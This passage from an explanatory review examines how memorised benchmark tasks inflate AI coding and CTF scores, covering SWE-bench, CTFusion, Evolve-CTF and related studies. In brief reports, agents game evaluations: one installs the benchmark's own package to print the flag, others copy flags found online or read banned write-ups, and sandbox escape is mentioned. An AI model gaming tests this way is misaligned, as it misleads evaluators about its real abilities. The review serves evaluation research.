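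The clearest example comes from software repair. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested ten models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Normally, the model receives a project's files and an issue (a user's report of a fault or a missing feature) and must change the code. Liang and colleagues gave the models only the project's name and the issue, and asked which file needed the change. The projects had 764 Python files on average.

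They repeated the test on 200 other SWE-bench tasks, on 217 mostly newer issues from the same 12 projects, and on 245 issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas. The table gives the percentage of correct file names. The last two columns leave out issues that contain a file path or an import statement, which can reveal the answer.

| Source of the issues | o3 | Claude 4 Opus | Average of ten models | o3, no paths or imports | Average, no paths or imports |
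|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 73 | 67.0 | 70 | 58.5 |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69 | 71 | 63.5 | 63 | 56.8 |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59 | 56 | 50.0 | 50 | 39.0 |
| Seven other projects | 55 | 56 | 50.4 | 47 | 37.4 |

The individual scores come from the paper's charts, and the averages are calculated from those scores. The abstract gives 53% as the highest accuracy on projects outside the benchmark, but the charts show slightly higher scores for the two best models.

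A model could identify the right file without having memorised it, because programmers name files by convention. One issue in the benchmark describes a fault in `RidgeClassifierCV`, part of scikit-learn's `linear_model` module. Anyone familiar with Python would look for a file with "ridge" in its name in a folder called `linear_model`. The models' 50% accuracy on unfamiliar issues shows that guessing, combined with general knowledge of popular projects, is often enough to find the right file.

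But it does not explain the whole result, because average accuracy is 17 points lower on the newer issues than on SWE-bench Verified, even though the newer issues come from projects with the same naming conventions. Excluding issues that contain paths or imports widens the gap to 19.5 points. Clearer wording in the Verified set, which human reviewers selected, can't explain much of the gap, because the models did nearly as well on other SWE-bench tasks. Some of the gap may arise because files have moved since the models were trained, or because the newer issues draw on the 12 projects in different proportions. Even so, exposure to the older issues and their fixes is the most likely explanation for a good part of it.

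Liang and colleagues also infer from the low scores on seven other projects that the models have a "repository-bias", an unusually good knowledge of the benchmark's 12 projects. The average scores give little support to this, because models did about equally well on newer issues from the 12 projects and on issues from the other seven. The age of the issue seems to matter more than the project.

In another test, Liang and colleagues removed the functions that the official fix changes, gave the models the issue and the rest of the file, and asked them to write the missing code. They measured the share of five-token sequences in each answer that also appeared in the official fix. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects, which agrees with the file-name results.

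Liang and colleagues' last test gave models only the lines just before each change. Models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks, depending on the model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some changes are only a line or two long and the paper gives no corresponding figure for new tasks.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* provided more direct evidence in February 2026. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the official fix or specific details of the problem statement word for word on certain tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, the models that reproduced fixes included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The Decoder also suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for retiring the benchmark, since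 contamination can inflate rivals' scores. But the finding is more credible because OpenAI included its own model among those affected.

OpenAI also found that models with prior exposure were more likely to succeed, because some of the benchmark's tests check for requirements missing from the task description. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI had recommended, estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. In one of them, the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A model that follows the instructions therefore fails this task, but it can pass if it remembers the original code and reproduces that instead.

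A faulty test can give an advantage to a model that has memorised the answer, even when the underlying problem is easy to solve. It also makes low scores harder to interpret, because a model that has not seen the task may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.

### Asking for a flag

The same approach suits CTFs, where the tester can withhold the challenge files and ask for the flag. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) did this for 88 reverse-engineering challenges, in which a solver has to work out what a compiled program does. The models received each challenge's description but no files or tools. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for two of the 27 picoCTF challenges (7.4%). Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 each scored 25.9% on partial matches, which were answers that shared at least four consecutive characters with the flag. On the 61 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, no model gave an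 exact flag, and at most 3.3% of answers were partial matches.

The two exact flags are strong evidence of exposure if they could not be worked out from the descriptions. The partial matches are much harder to interpret. Flags often spell out a phrase related to the challenge, so a model could get four characters right by guessing a likely word. But some competitions give each participant a flag with a different random ending, so a model that remembers another participant's flag would get only a partial match. Benkraouda and colleagues report no control that would separate these explanations.

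A stricter version gives the model only the competition, the year and the challenge's name. The competition and year are needed because organisers reuse names. The tester also invents an equal number of challenge names in the same style, writes a plausible flag for each, and keeps the invented names and flags offline. The model gets the same question about real and invented challenges, and a program scores both sets of answers the same way.

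If 7 of 27 answers partly matched the real flags and 6 of 27 partly matched the invented ones, guessing would explain almost the whole result. If no answers partly matched the invented flags, recall would be a much better explanation. The tester should also count how often the model gives a flag for an invented challenge instead of replying "I don't know", since a model that readily makes up flags will produce more accidental matches.

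Flags with a random part are the most useful for this test. Eight random hexadecimal digits allow about 4.3 billion possibilities, so even one exact answer is hard to attribute to luck. A model may reproduce a flag when given the task's full description but not when given only its name, so the tester can try both prompts and use descriptions of invented tasks as a control for the full description.

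### What each safeguard leaves open

Benchmark makers try to prevent exposure as well as detect it, usually by keeping the tasks private or writing new ones. In their taxonomy of August 2026, Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by the safeguard that it defeats:

| Type | What reaches the model | Safeguard it defeats | Safeguard that can still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | the task or its answer, even in other words | overlap filters, if the wording has changed | keeping the test private |
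| Derivative | the source document behind the task | keeping the test private | controlling the sources, or combining several in one task |
| Temporal | the outcome of the event in question | controlling the sources | using events after the training cutoff |
| Distributional | the pattern that the task follows | writing new tasks after the cutoff | altering tasks and comparing the scores |
| Acquired | the answer, during the test itself | every control on training data | isolating the test and reading the trace |

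A private challenge based on a published vulnerability report can have derivative contamination, because the model may know the report. A completely new challenge with a familiar weakness can have distributional contamination, which corresponds to template recall. Acquired contamination occurs during a single run, as when an agent in *CTFusion* (2026) installed the benchmark's own software package and printed the flag. An agent can also defeat isolation by breaking out of its sandbox.

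The taxonomy is considerably broader than the definition of contamination based on training data, which covers only direct cases and some derivative ones. Overlap searches and canaries address only direct contamination. A withheld-input test may also reveal derivative or temporal contamination, since its result does not depend on where the model learned the answer.

The scheme is useful for planning a benchmark, but people do not yet apply it consistently. Two outside coders assessed published evaluations using a questionnaire based on the scheme. Their agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. None of the audited documents addressed all five types.

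### A leakage check on a security benchmark

*VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) took several of these precautions. Each of its 75 tasks gives an agent a real software project and the identifier of a known vulnerability in a component the project uses. The agent has to decide whether the vulnerability affects the project and, if it does not, give the reason. The cases come from public pull requests (proposals to change a project's code), so models could have seen the material. Five annotators produced the correct labels, which were not public. The researchers also removed each project's version history from the test environment.

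To check for leakage, the researchers first read the pull requests behind all 75 cases. Only three discussed whether the vulnerability was exploitable, and none contained the annotators' chosen label. The researchers then gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 the beginnings of 19 pull requests and asked for the continuation, with web access and tools switched off. All 19 predated the models' cutoffs, were written by people rather than automated programs, and were long enough for a meaningful test. Of the 38 responses, 31 did not match and six were refusals or empty. The only exact match was a ten-token sequence that repeated the pull request's title, which was already in the prompt.

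The check makes direct contamination unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against derivative contamination. A model might have learned from public advisories or discussions elsewhere that a component is harmless in a particular project, even if those sources don't quote the pull request. A withheld-input test could examine this by giving the model only the project's name and the vulnerability's identifier. The test would have to allow for guessing, since always answering "not affected" is right in 70.7% of the cases.

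### Exposure, use and absence

Evidence of exposure does not prove that a model used its memory during a test. Opus 4.7 printed two of the 27 picoCTF flags without the files, but solved 25 of the tasks with the files and the default prompt. Recall of complete flags, as far as the test could detect it, explains at most two of those solves. Even in those two, the agent may have found the flag by analysing the program, which it could not do in the withheld-input test.

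OpenAI's finding that exposure is associated with success is better evidence that models use what they saw in training, but models with more exposure may also be more capable for other reasons. Comparing models that differ only in whether they were trained on the tasks would rule that out.

A negative result does not prove that the training data was clean. A model may refuse to reproduce a text it has memorised, or may reproduce it only with a different prompt. It may also have retained the method from a write-up but not the flag, so asking for the flag would not reveal that the write-up still helps. Small samples add to the uncertainty. If a model reproduces none of 19 randomly chosen documents, the share it could reproduce might still be as high as 15%, at the 95% confidence level. Angulo and colleagues argue that, for models whose weights and training data are private, the truthful entry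 for direct contamination is often "unknown", and their disclosure form accepts that answer.

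## Comparing old tasks with new ones

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a task written after its training ended. Evaluators can therefore compare a model's success on tasks from before its training cutoff with its success on later ones, without access to the training data. If the model does much worse on the later tasks, it may have memorised some of the earlier ones, but the later tasks may also be harder. A variant gap compares each task with an altered version of itself, whereas this method compares two separate groups of tasks, so any difference between the groups can affect the result.

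### Choosing the date

The evaluator first has to establish when training ended. Before any scored run, *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, fixed a list of the models' cutoffs, took the latest one (31 January 2026, for Claude Opus 4.8) and added 30 days. The new problems all date from after the resulting limit, 2 March 2026. Before each run, a program also checked that the service was supplying the intended model, since a substitute with a later cutoff would have spoiled the comparison. Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable, as DeepSeek's model gave three different answers, ranging from July 2023 to July 2024.

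### Five live competitions

For *CTFusion*, a team at the South Korean university KAIST entered agents in five online competitions in July and August 2025: CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WwCTF, SekaiCTF and ScriptCTF. The team tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose cutoffs fall between April 2024 and early 2025. Each model ran in two agent systems, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER.

Entering the six agents as separate teams would have distorted the public rankings, while a shared account would have shown each agent what the others had solved. The researchers therefore put a program between the agents and the competition website. It kept a separate record for each agent and sent the organisers only the first correct flag for each challenge. When another agent later found the same flag, the program checked it locally.

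The same agents also attempted 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, which date from 2017 to 2023. In both settings, the team measured pass@3, with a limit of about $3 in model fees per attempt. The solved-task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Agent system | Solved, of 180 old tasks | Solved, of 176 live tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 35 (19.4%) | 17 (9.7%) |
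| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 26 (14.4%) | 9 (5.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 31 (17.2%) | 12 (6.8%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 23 (12.8%) | 10 (5.7%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 22 (12.2%) | 9 (5.1%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 19 (10.6%) | 9 (5.1%) |

The total of 176 live tasks is an inference. The paper's appendix gives challenge counts for four of the competitions, totalling 139, but not for ScriptCTF. Since every competition had between 16 and 55 challenges, 176 is the only total that fits the published percentages.

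On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the live ones. Averaged over the two agent systems, GPT-4.1 came first on both sets of tasks, Gemini second and Claude third. The matching order could easily be a coincidence, because neighbouring models were only four solves apart on the live tasks, and with D-CIPHER Gemini solved one more of them than GPT-4.1. If the match held generally, an old benchmark could still rank models correctly even when it overstated their success.

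### The uncertainty in one comparison

With EnIGMA, GPT-4.1 solved 19.4% of the old tasks and 9.7% of the live ones, a difference of 9.8 percentage points before rounding. The standard error of a difference between two independent success rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, measured on *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> tasks, is

√( *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*n*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*<sub>2</sub> ).

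The standard error of the gap between old and live tasks is about 3.7 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 to 17.0 points. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain. The success rate on old tasks could be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.5 times the rate on live ones.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes the tasks are independent. Challenges by the same organisers tend to resemble one another, and WwCTF alone supplied 55 of the 176 live tasks. The differences in the other five rows of the table are in the same direction, but they come from the same two sets of tasks, so they cannot show whether five other competitions would have given a similar result.

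### Adjusting for difficulty

A difference in difficulty could produce the whole gap. An agent that has memorised nothing might solve 30% of easy challenges and 2% of hard ones, whatever their age. It would then score 14.3% on a set in which 44% of the challenges were easy, and 6.2% on a set in which 15% were. These are almost exactly the averages in *CTFusion*.

The researchers compared the difficulty of the two sets of challenges using event weights from CTFtime, a website that ranks competition teams. CTFtime bases these weights on participation, team placings and community votes. The NYU rounds had an average weight of 31.6 and the live competitions 39.6, which suggests that the live challenges were somewhat harder. The researchers consider the two sets broadly comparable.

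A weight describes a whole event, though, and these agents' results did not follow the weights closely. All six model-agent pairs were ranked at UIUCTF, which had the highest weight (69), but five were unranked at SekaiCTF (55) and two at CubeCTF (25). An evaluator can use weights to avoid comparing a beginners' event with an elite final, but not to calculate how much a difference of eight in average weight should lower the success rate.

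The spending limit may also have widened the gap. On NYU CTF Bench, 45% of failed attempts ended because the agent had reached the limit. If new challenges take more steps, the same limit will stop more attempts on them, even when the agent's approach is sound.

Human solve rates are more precise because they apply to individual challenges. In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*, Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues divided the number of teams that solved a challenge by the number that solved at least one challenge in the same competition. An evaluator could match each new challenge with an old one that had a similar rate, or compare old and new challenges within easy, medium and hard groups.

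This would correct for much of the difference in difficulty, but teams have changed since the old challenges appeared, and many now use models themselves. In the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a competition run by the training company Hack The Box, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). The median solve came 13.8 hours into the event, compared with 26 hours two years earlier, though the challenges and participants had also changed, so the difference cannot be attributed to AI alone. A 2026 challenge that 30% of AI-assisted teams solved may well be harder than a 2018 challenge that 30% of unassisted teams solved. Matching the two would then exaggerate the effect of memorisation.

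People and agents also find different things hard. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared human teams with 12 combinations of models and agent systems on 17 challenges from a live event. About 92% of the agents solved one logic challenge, compared with 44% of the human teams, but the human teams had a higher success rate in reverse engineering. Two challenges with the same human solve rate can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

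Testing an older model on both sets of tasks avoids some of these problems. Suppose that model A's training ended in 2022 and model B's in 2024, and that both attempt challenges from 2023 and 2025. All the challenges are new to A, so if its success rate falls from 20% on the 2023 challenges to 12% on the 2025 ones, memorisation cannot be the reason. If B's falls from 40% to 22%, its drop is ten points larger than A's, possibly because B was exposed to the 2023 challenges in training. But the relative drops are similar, since A's success rate on the newer challenges is 60% of its rate on the older ones and B's is 55%. The conclusion depends on whether greater difficulty lowers success rates by a fixed number of points or by a fixed proportion, and two sets of results are not enough to determine which.

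### Web search and an instruction to ignore prior knowledge

The *CTFusion* team ran two further experiments on the old tasks. In one, it gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and told it to begin every plan with a search. Average success over the three models rose from 12.59% (68 solves out of 540) to 24.07% (130 solves). The researchers found 71 cases in the logs in which the agent used an existing solution. It copied the flag directly in 63 and followed a write-up in the other eight.

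Copying could account for the whole improvement. If each of the 71 cases of copying led to a different solve, only 59 other solves remain, fewer than the agent managed without the search tool. The paper does not report how many of the copied challenges the agent could have solved without copying. Trace-level classification of the kind Milner and colleagues propose could address this question.

Copying a solution from the web during a test is acquired contamination, not memorisation. However, the agents found the solutions on public sites such as GitHub and CTFtime, where developers could also have collected them as training data. Searching does not always involve copying. On one 2023 challenge, the agent read general tutorials and then analysed the program itself, and the version without search also solved the challenge.

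In the other experiment, the team added a prompt instruction telling the agent to rely on its own reasoning and not to use pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available by then. The other two models' combined solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The researchers conclude that a significant part of D-CIPHER's success on the benchmark probably came from recalling or reconstructing known solutions.

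The numbers are too small to support this. The two rates differ by 3.9 points. Treated as independent samples, they give a 95% confidence interval of −0.8 to 8.6 for the difference, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten. A paired test could be more sensitive, since both versions attempted the same tasks, but it needs the result for each task and the paper gives only totals.

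Even a larger drop would be hard to interpret. A model has no known way to switch off part of what it has learned, and it may not be able to distinguish a remembered solution from one it has worked out. The researchers meant to leave available the general knowledge a model needs to use security tools, but a model that followed the instruction literally might avoid standard techniques or give up sooner. Repeating the live tasks with the same instruction would be a useful control. The model has no stored solutions to those tasks, so a similar proportional drop in success would mean that the instruction was impairing the agent in general.

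### Newer models on new challenges

The three models in *CTFusion* are old, so their scores don't show what current agents can do. Newer models have done much better on new challenges. In *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a poster at a 2026 security conference, Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama tested agents on 28 binary exploitation challenges, in which the solver has to find a flaw in a compiled program and use it to take control. The challenges came from competitions held between September 2025 and March 2026, after the training cutoffs of both models tested. Each run had a newly generated random flag, and the researchers discarded runs in which an agent broke the rules, for example by reading a published write-up.

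Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code solved 11 of the 28 challenges (39%), and GPT-5.3 in Codex solved 16 (57%). With so few challenges, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 24% to 58% and 39% to 73%. The older model-agent pairs in *CTFusion* solved between 6% and 18% of the binary-exploitation challenges in NYU CTF Bench, all of which they could have seen in training. The conditions differed, since Fujiwara and colleagues limited each attempt to an hour, whereas *CTFusion* set a limit of 3 dollars. But memorising particular challenges can hardly explain why the newer models did better, because they had not seen the challenges they were given.

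The agents found the flaw in 27 and 26 of the 28 challenges, but got through the next difficult stage in only 15 and 18. Operating systems place parts of a program at random memory addresses, and at this stage the agents had to discover those addresses before they could use the flaw. They often tried to go straight from the flaw to the final goal.

When the researchers gave the agents two hours on the challenges they had failed, the totals rose to 16 and 23. Some of this increase may come from the extra attempts, since the agents retried only the unsolved challenges. On eight of the hardest challenges, the researchers also supplied logs of the agent's own failed runs, and the success rate per attempt rose from 2% to 26%. An agent repeating a fixed recipe would not have benefited from these logs, so the improvement is some evidence of adaptation.

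Nishizaka and colleagues tested three agents on 24 reverse-engineering challenges from 15 competitions in 2025. With their standard tools, Codex solved 14 (58%), Claude Code 15 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro 19 (79%). The researchers ran the tests in December 2025 and acknowledge that the training data might have included some challenges from earlier in the year.

Their list of event dates allows a rough check. Six of the challenges come from competitions held in December, probably too late to be in any of the models' training data. Counting one result per agent on each challenge, the three agents solved 11 of 18 (61%) for December and 37 of 54 (69%) for March to October. Six challenges are far too few to measure the effect of exposure, but there is no sign that the agents depended on it for most of their success.

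Neither study tested its agents on an older set of similar challenges, so neither can measure a gap between old and new. Milner and colleagues tested six models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with a $3 limit like the one in *CTFusion*, but only on existing benchmarks. Comparing one group's results on old tasks with another group's results on new ones would not measure the gap either, because the agent system affects results too much. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 3 of the 17 challenges with one agent system and 12 with another.

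Results from live competitions also show that agents can solve new challenges. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered GPT-5 in three events. It placed 25th of 368 teams in the most prestigious, the ASIS qualifier. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) reports that an autonomous system won a university competition in November 2025, solving 26 challenges when no human team solved more than 24. This event was much smaller, and only 22 teams solved any challenges.

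The NeuroGrid competition, also in November 2025, had a larger field. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision and 958 human-only teams attempted the same 36 challenges. Three of the challenges went unsolved by every AI team. The best human team completed all 36, and the best AI team completed 32.

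*Cybersecurity AI* (Veas Chavez, del Mundo de Torres and Turiel, 2025) describes Jeopardy competitions as a "solved game" for well-engineered agents. That claim was premature in 2025, when the paper's agent obtained 41 of 45 flags at NeuroGrid but only 30 of 77 in three hours at Cyber Apocalypse. By the 2026 DiceCTF qualifier, models were solving every binary-exploitation challenge except the hardest, a Linux kernel challenge, according to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026). People often choose the challenges and correct the models' mistakes in such events, so the results reflect the ability of the whole team as much as that of the models.

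### New challenges and remembered methods

Reworr and colleagues write that the challenges were unpublished and new, "ruling out memorization". Their novelty rules out verbatim recall of the flags, but not template recall, in which an agent applies a solution method it has memorised. For example, an organiser might hide a new flag by combining each of its characters with the same secret byte. Many tutorials explain that there are only 256 possible bytes and that a short program can try them all. An agent that remembers this method will recover the flag after working out only which tutorial applies.

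Some of the successes that Nishizaka and colleagues report may have come about in a similar way. Only 2.1% of human teams solved a challenge called pipe-dream, yet all three agents did. The program hid a familiar type of pipe puzzle, and the researchers suggest that the agents recognised the pattern from examples they had learned. Three other challenges that all the agents solved also hid well-known logic puzzles.

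All three agents failed on a challenge whose program ran on a modified version of WebAssembly, a common instruction format, with the meanings of the instruction codes scrambled. The agents kept relying on the standard meanings. About 3.5% of the teams in the competition solved the challenge, and human solvers could consult the original source code to work out the change. The other challenge was also new and about as hard for human teams, but the important difference was that standard knowledge still applied to it.

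Macaulay and colleagues observed the same division in live competitions. Models reliably solved challenges built on well-documented weaknesses, but had more trouble with flaws specific to one application's logic and with unfamiliar mathematics. The researchers add that these harder challenges gradually become easier for models once a write-up appears. They attribute the failures to the lack of an earlier pattern to copy, which fits their observations, but undocumented problems may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

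One challenge that GPT-5 solved at the ASIS event shows how hard it can be to tell a known method from new reasoning. The challenge, Empties, used a custom signature scheme that hid a 21,481-bit secret key with random noise. Reworr and colleagues found that the noise was slightly uneven and flipped a bit only 42% of the time. The 19 available messages supplied 760 noisy readings of each key bit. About 319 of those readings should be 1 if the key bit is 0, compared with about 441 if it is 1. Random variation typically shifts these counts by only about 14, so counting the ones reveals nearly every bit.

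Averaging many noisy readings is a standard statistical technique that GPT-5 had certainly met in training. But it also had to recognise that this unfamiliar scheme supplied such readings and work out how to extract them. Only 32 of 368 human teams solved the challenge. Solving it is better evidence of transferable reasoning than solving a tutorial exercise. However, Reworr and colleagues could not see the model's internal reasoning and reconstructed the derivation from its solution, so they cannot rule out that GPT-5 had seen an attack on a similar scheme.

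### Private test ranges

A test range is a simulated network in which an agent must move between machines, usually by using what it finds on each to reach the next. If the evaluators build the range themselves and never publish it, there are no write-ups to memorise or find online. A range that takes many steps is also harder to complete with a single remembered trick.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an evaluation on CTF-style challenges in February 2026. According to Macaulay and colleagues, the best models solved nearly all the medium-to-hard challenges and a substantial share of the hardest ones the evaluators could build. The Institute also found that the length of cyber task a model can reliably complete was doubling every few months.

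The evaluation used public challenge sets for school and university students, so the models may have seen some of those tasks or their solutions. Success on the challenges that the Institute built itself is stronger evidence against verbatim recall than success on the public ones, provided that the Institute kept its own challenges private. Macaulay and colleagues give no percentages for either group, so readers cannot tell how much lower the success rate was on unfamiliar tasks. The challenges were also not full test ranges, so the results do not establish whether an agent could carry out a plan across a large unfamiliar network.

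A private range can still contain familiar problems. Its machines usually run common software with known types of weakness, and penetration-testing courses teach a standard order in which to look for them. An agent could follow this order through most of a private network. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues (2026) gave ten models ten challenges, each on a virtual machine, and awarded partial credit for reaching checkpoints. The best model completed 35% of the checkpoints on average. The agents did best on common types of challenge and worst on tasks that required unusual discoveries or longer adaptation. Reliance on templates would produce this pattern, although the unusual tasks may also have been harder.

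Evaluators can make a cyber range more informative by including steps that depend on facts invented for that network, such as a naming rule that an agent can learn only from documents on an earlier machine. They also need several different ranges. If an agent fails at the fifth of 30 steps, it never attempts the other 25, so a single range gives much less evidence than 30 separate tasks. Repeated testing of a commercial model can also expose a private range, because the agent sends what it sees to the developer's servers with every step.

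### Previously unknown vulnerabilities

When an agent finds a vulnerability that nobody has reported, there is no published solution to that exact problem, and no challenge designer has made sure that a solution exists. Reworr and colleagues cite 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities that AI systems found in widely used open-source software during a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The systems fixed 11 of them without human help. *CTFusion* cites XBOW, an automated system that reached first place in the US rankings of HackerOne, a platform where companies pay for reports of vulnerabilities.

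These discoveries are strong evidence that automated systems can do useful work on real software, but they do not show how the systems did it. Conventional analysis tools may have done some of the searching. A model may also have applied a remembered pattern, since programmers make the same kinds of mistake repeatedly. A model trained on many reports about programs that fail to check the length of their input can use the method in those reports to look for a new vulnerability in a program it has never seen.

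CTF write-ups can teach such patterns too. Macaulay and colleagues point out that many challenges recreate real vulnerabilities so that people can practise on them. They also found that models were unexpectedly good at exploiting web browsers, which is difficult for people but has been the subject of much published research. Success on hard new browser problems may therefore reflect extensive training material as well as an ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

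A list of discoveries also doesn't show how often a system succeeds. Finding 18 vulnerabilities in 20 programs would be more impressive than finding 18 in 20,000 while sending the programs' developers thousands of false reports. To calculate a success rate, an evaluator needs to know how many programs the system searched, how much it spent, how many of its reports were wrong and where people intervened. The evaluator should also search bug trackers and unreleased fixes, in case someone had publicly described the flaw before the model's training ended.

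Discovering a flaw is better evidence of reasoning when the flaw depends on how a particular program works. A system could find a missing length check in a new place by following a checklist. But if a flaw arises only because two parts of one program make conflicting assumptions, the system has to work out what each part assumes, and a remembered pattern helps much less.

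## Rewriting a task without changing its solution

An evaluator can rewrite a task's program without changing what it does (a semantics-preserving transformation) and test an agent on both versions, instead of comparing old tasks with new ones. An agent that understood the original should also solve the rewritten version, while one that relied on recognising the text may fail.

### Metamorphic testing

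This is a form of metamorphic testing, in which a tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer. Software engineers use it when they cannot easily check an answer directly. For example, a tester may not know how many files on a large disk exceed 10 MB, but if a search for files over 20 MB returns more results than a search for files over 10 MB, the search program has a fault.

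A tester who changes a task needs a rule for deriving the new correct answer from the original one. A semantics-preserving transformation leaves the answer the same, whereas reversing the signs in the `find` task changes the correct command.

This short Python program counts the file sizes above a limit:

```
def count_large(sizes, limit):
    count = 0
    for size in sizes:
        if size > limit:
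            count += 1
    return count
```

Here is the same program with new names and an unused loop:

```
def maple(river, stone):
    cloud = 0
    while len(river) < 0:
        stone = stone * 2
    for lamp in river:
        if lamp > stone:
            cloud += 1
    return cloud
```

Given the sizes 5, 12 and 30 and a limit of 10, both programs return 2. The `while` loop would double the limit, but it never runs because a list cannot have a negative length. A solver can work this out from the code without having seen either program before.

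Rewriting a program can easily change its behaviour by accident. In Java, `i++` and `i += 1` both add one to `i`, but `x = i++` stores the old value in `x` and `x = (i += 1)` stores the new one. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) collected 39 transformations from four publications that were supposed to preserve behaviour, and a manual check found that 23 of them changed it. If an evaluator misses such a change, a model that reads the code correctly can appear to have relied on memory.

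### Evolve-CTF

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) applied metamorphic testing to CTFs with a tool called Evolve-CTF. They started with the Python challenges in Cybench and InterCode-CTF and kept those that earlier models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, could solve reliably. After they removed some that the tool could not process or verify, 16 challenges remained, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode-CTF. In three of these the agent must decrypt something, in ten it must modify the supplied program or extract information from it, and in three it only needs to run the program.

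The tool can make seven kinds of change:

- **Renaming** replaces the name of every variable, function and class in the original program with programming terms or random strings.
- **Loops** adds nested loops that never run, often with conditions complicated enough to hide this.
- **Conditionals** adds branches that never run, or wraps existing code in error handling that has no effect.
- **Functions** adds definitions that the program does not need.
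- **Comments** adds plausible programming remarks or meaningless text.
- **All four insertions** combines the last four changes, with a limited budget for each so that the program grows about as much as it would with one of them.
- **Obfuscation** uses an outside tool, PyObfuscator, to rename everything, encrypt the text strings and compress the program.

Each version of a challenge has original or new names, has no insertion or one of the five kinds, and is either obfuscated or not, which makes 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 versions. They form a tree with the original at its root, and every other version differs from its parent by one change. Subtracting a version's success rate from its parent's therefore gives the effect of that change on top of the earlier ones. The tool also runs each challenge's reference solution to confirm that every version is still solvable.

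Honarvar and colleagues tested nine models released between June and December 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. They also tested four of the models with a high reasoning setting, making 13 configurations. They ran each configuration five times on every version of every challenge, for a total of 24,960 runs. In each run, the agent could use a shell and Python, submit up to three flags and use up to 200,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of runs that found the flag, with each figure based on 1,040 runs.

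| Inserted code | Original names | Renamed | Original names, obfuscated | Renamed, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 97.3 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Loops | 88.5 | 81.2 | 24.6 | 25.1 |
| Conditionals | 95.1 | 91.0 | 22.9 | 24.5 |
| Functions | 94.3 | 89.4 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| Comments | 97.0 | 96.1 | 28.8 | 27.4 |
| All four insertions | 64.0 | 55.7 | 24.7 | 24.2 |

Renaming alone produced a variant gap of only 0.7 percentage points, so success on these challenges did not depend on familiar names. Renaming had a larger effect when the program also contained unused code, lowering success by 7.3 points in programs with extra loops and by 8.3 points in programs with all four insertions. The original names may have helped agents tell the real program from the additions, which would be useful even to an agent that had never seen the challenge.

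The four insertions also did more damage together than their separate effects would predict. If each one lowered the success rate by the same proportion regardless of the others, the combined rate would be

98.0% × (88.5/98.0) × (95.1/98.0) × (94.3/98.0) × (97.0/98.0) ≈ 82%.

The measured rate was 64.0%, about 18 points lower. The difference is more striking because the limited budget leaves the combined version with less of each insertion than the single versions. One possible reason is that an agent can learn to skip one kind of unused code but finds a mixture harder to ignore. The insertions are also not independent, because the tool can put new functions inside the loops and branches it has already added.

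The averages understate the effect on challenges that require the agent to understand the program. Agents solved the three run-only challenges almost every time, however heavily the tool had altered them. Assuming a 100% success rate on those three, their rate on the other 13 was about 98% for the originals, 56% with all four insertions and 12% with obfuscation alone.

### Added work or lost memory

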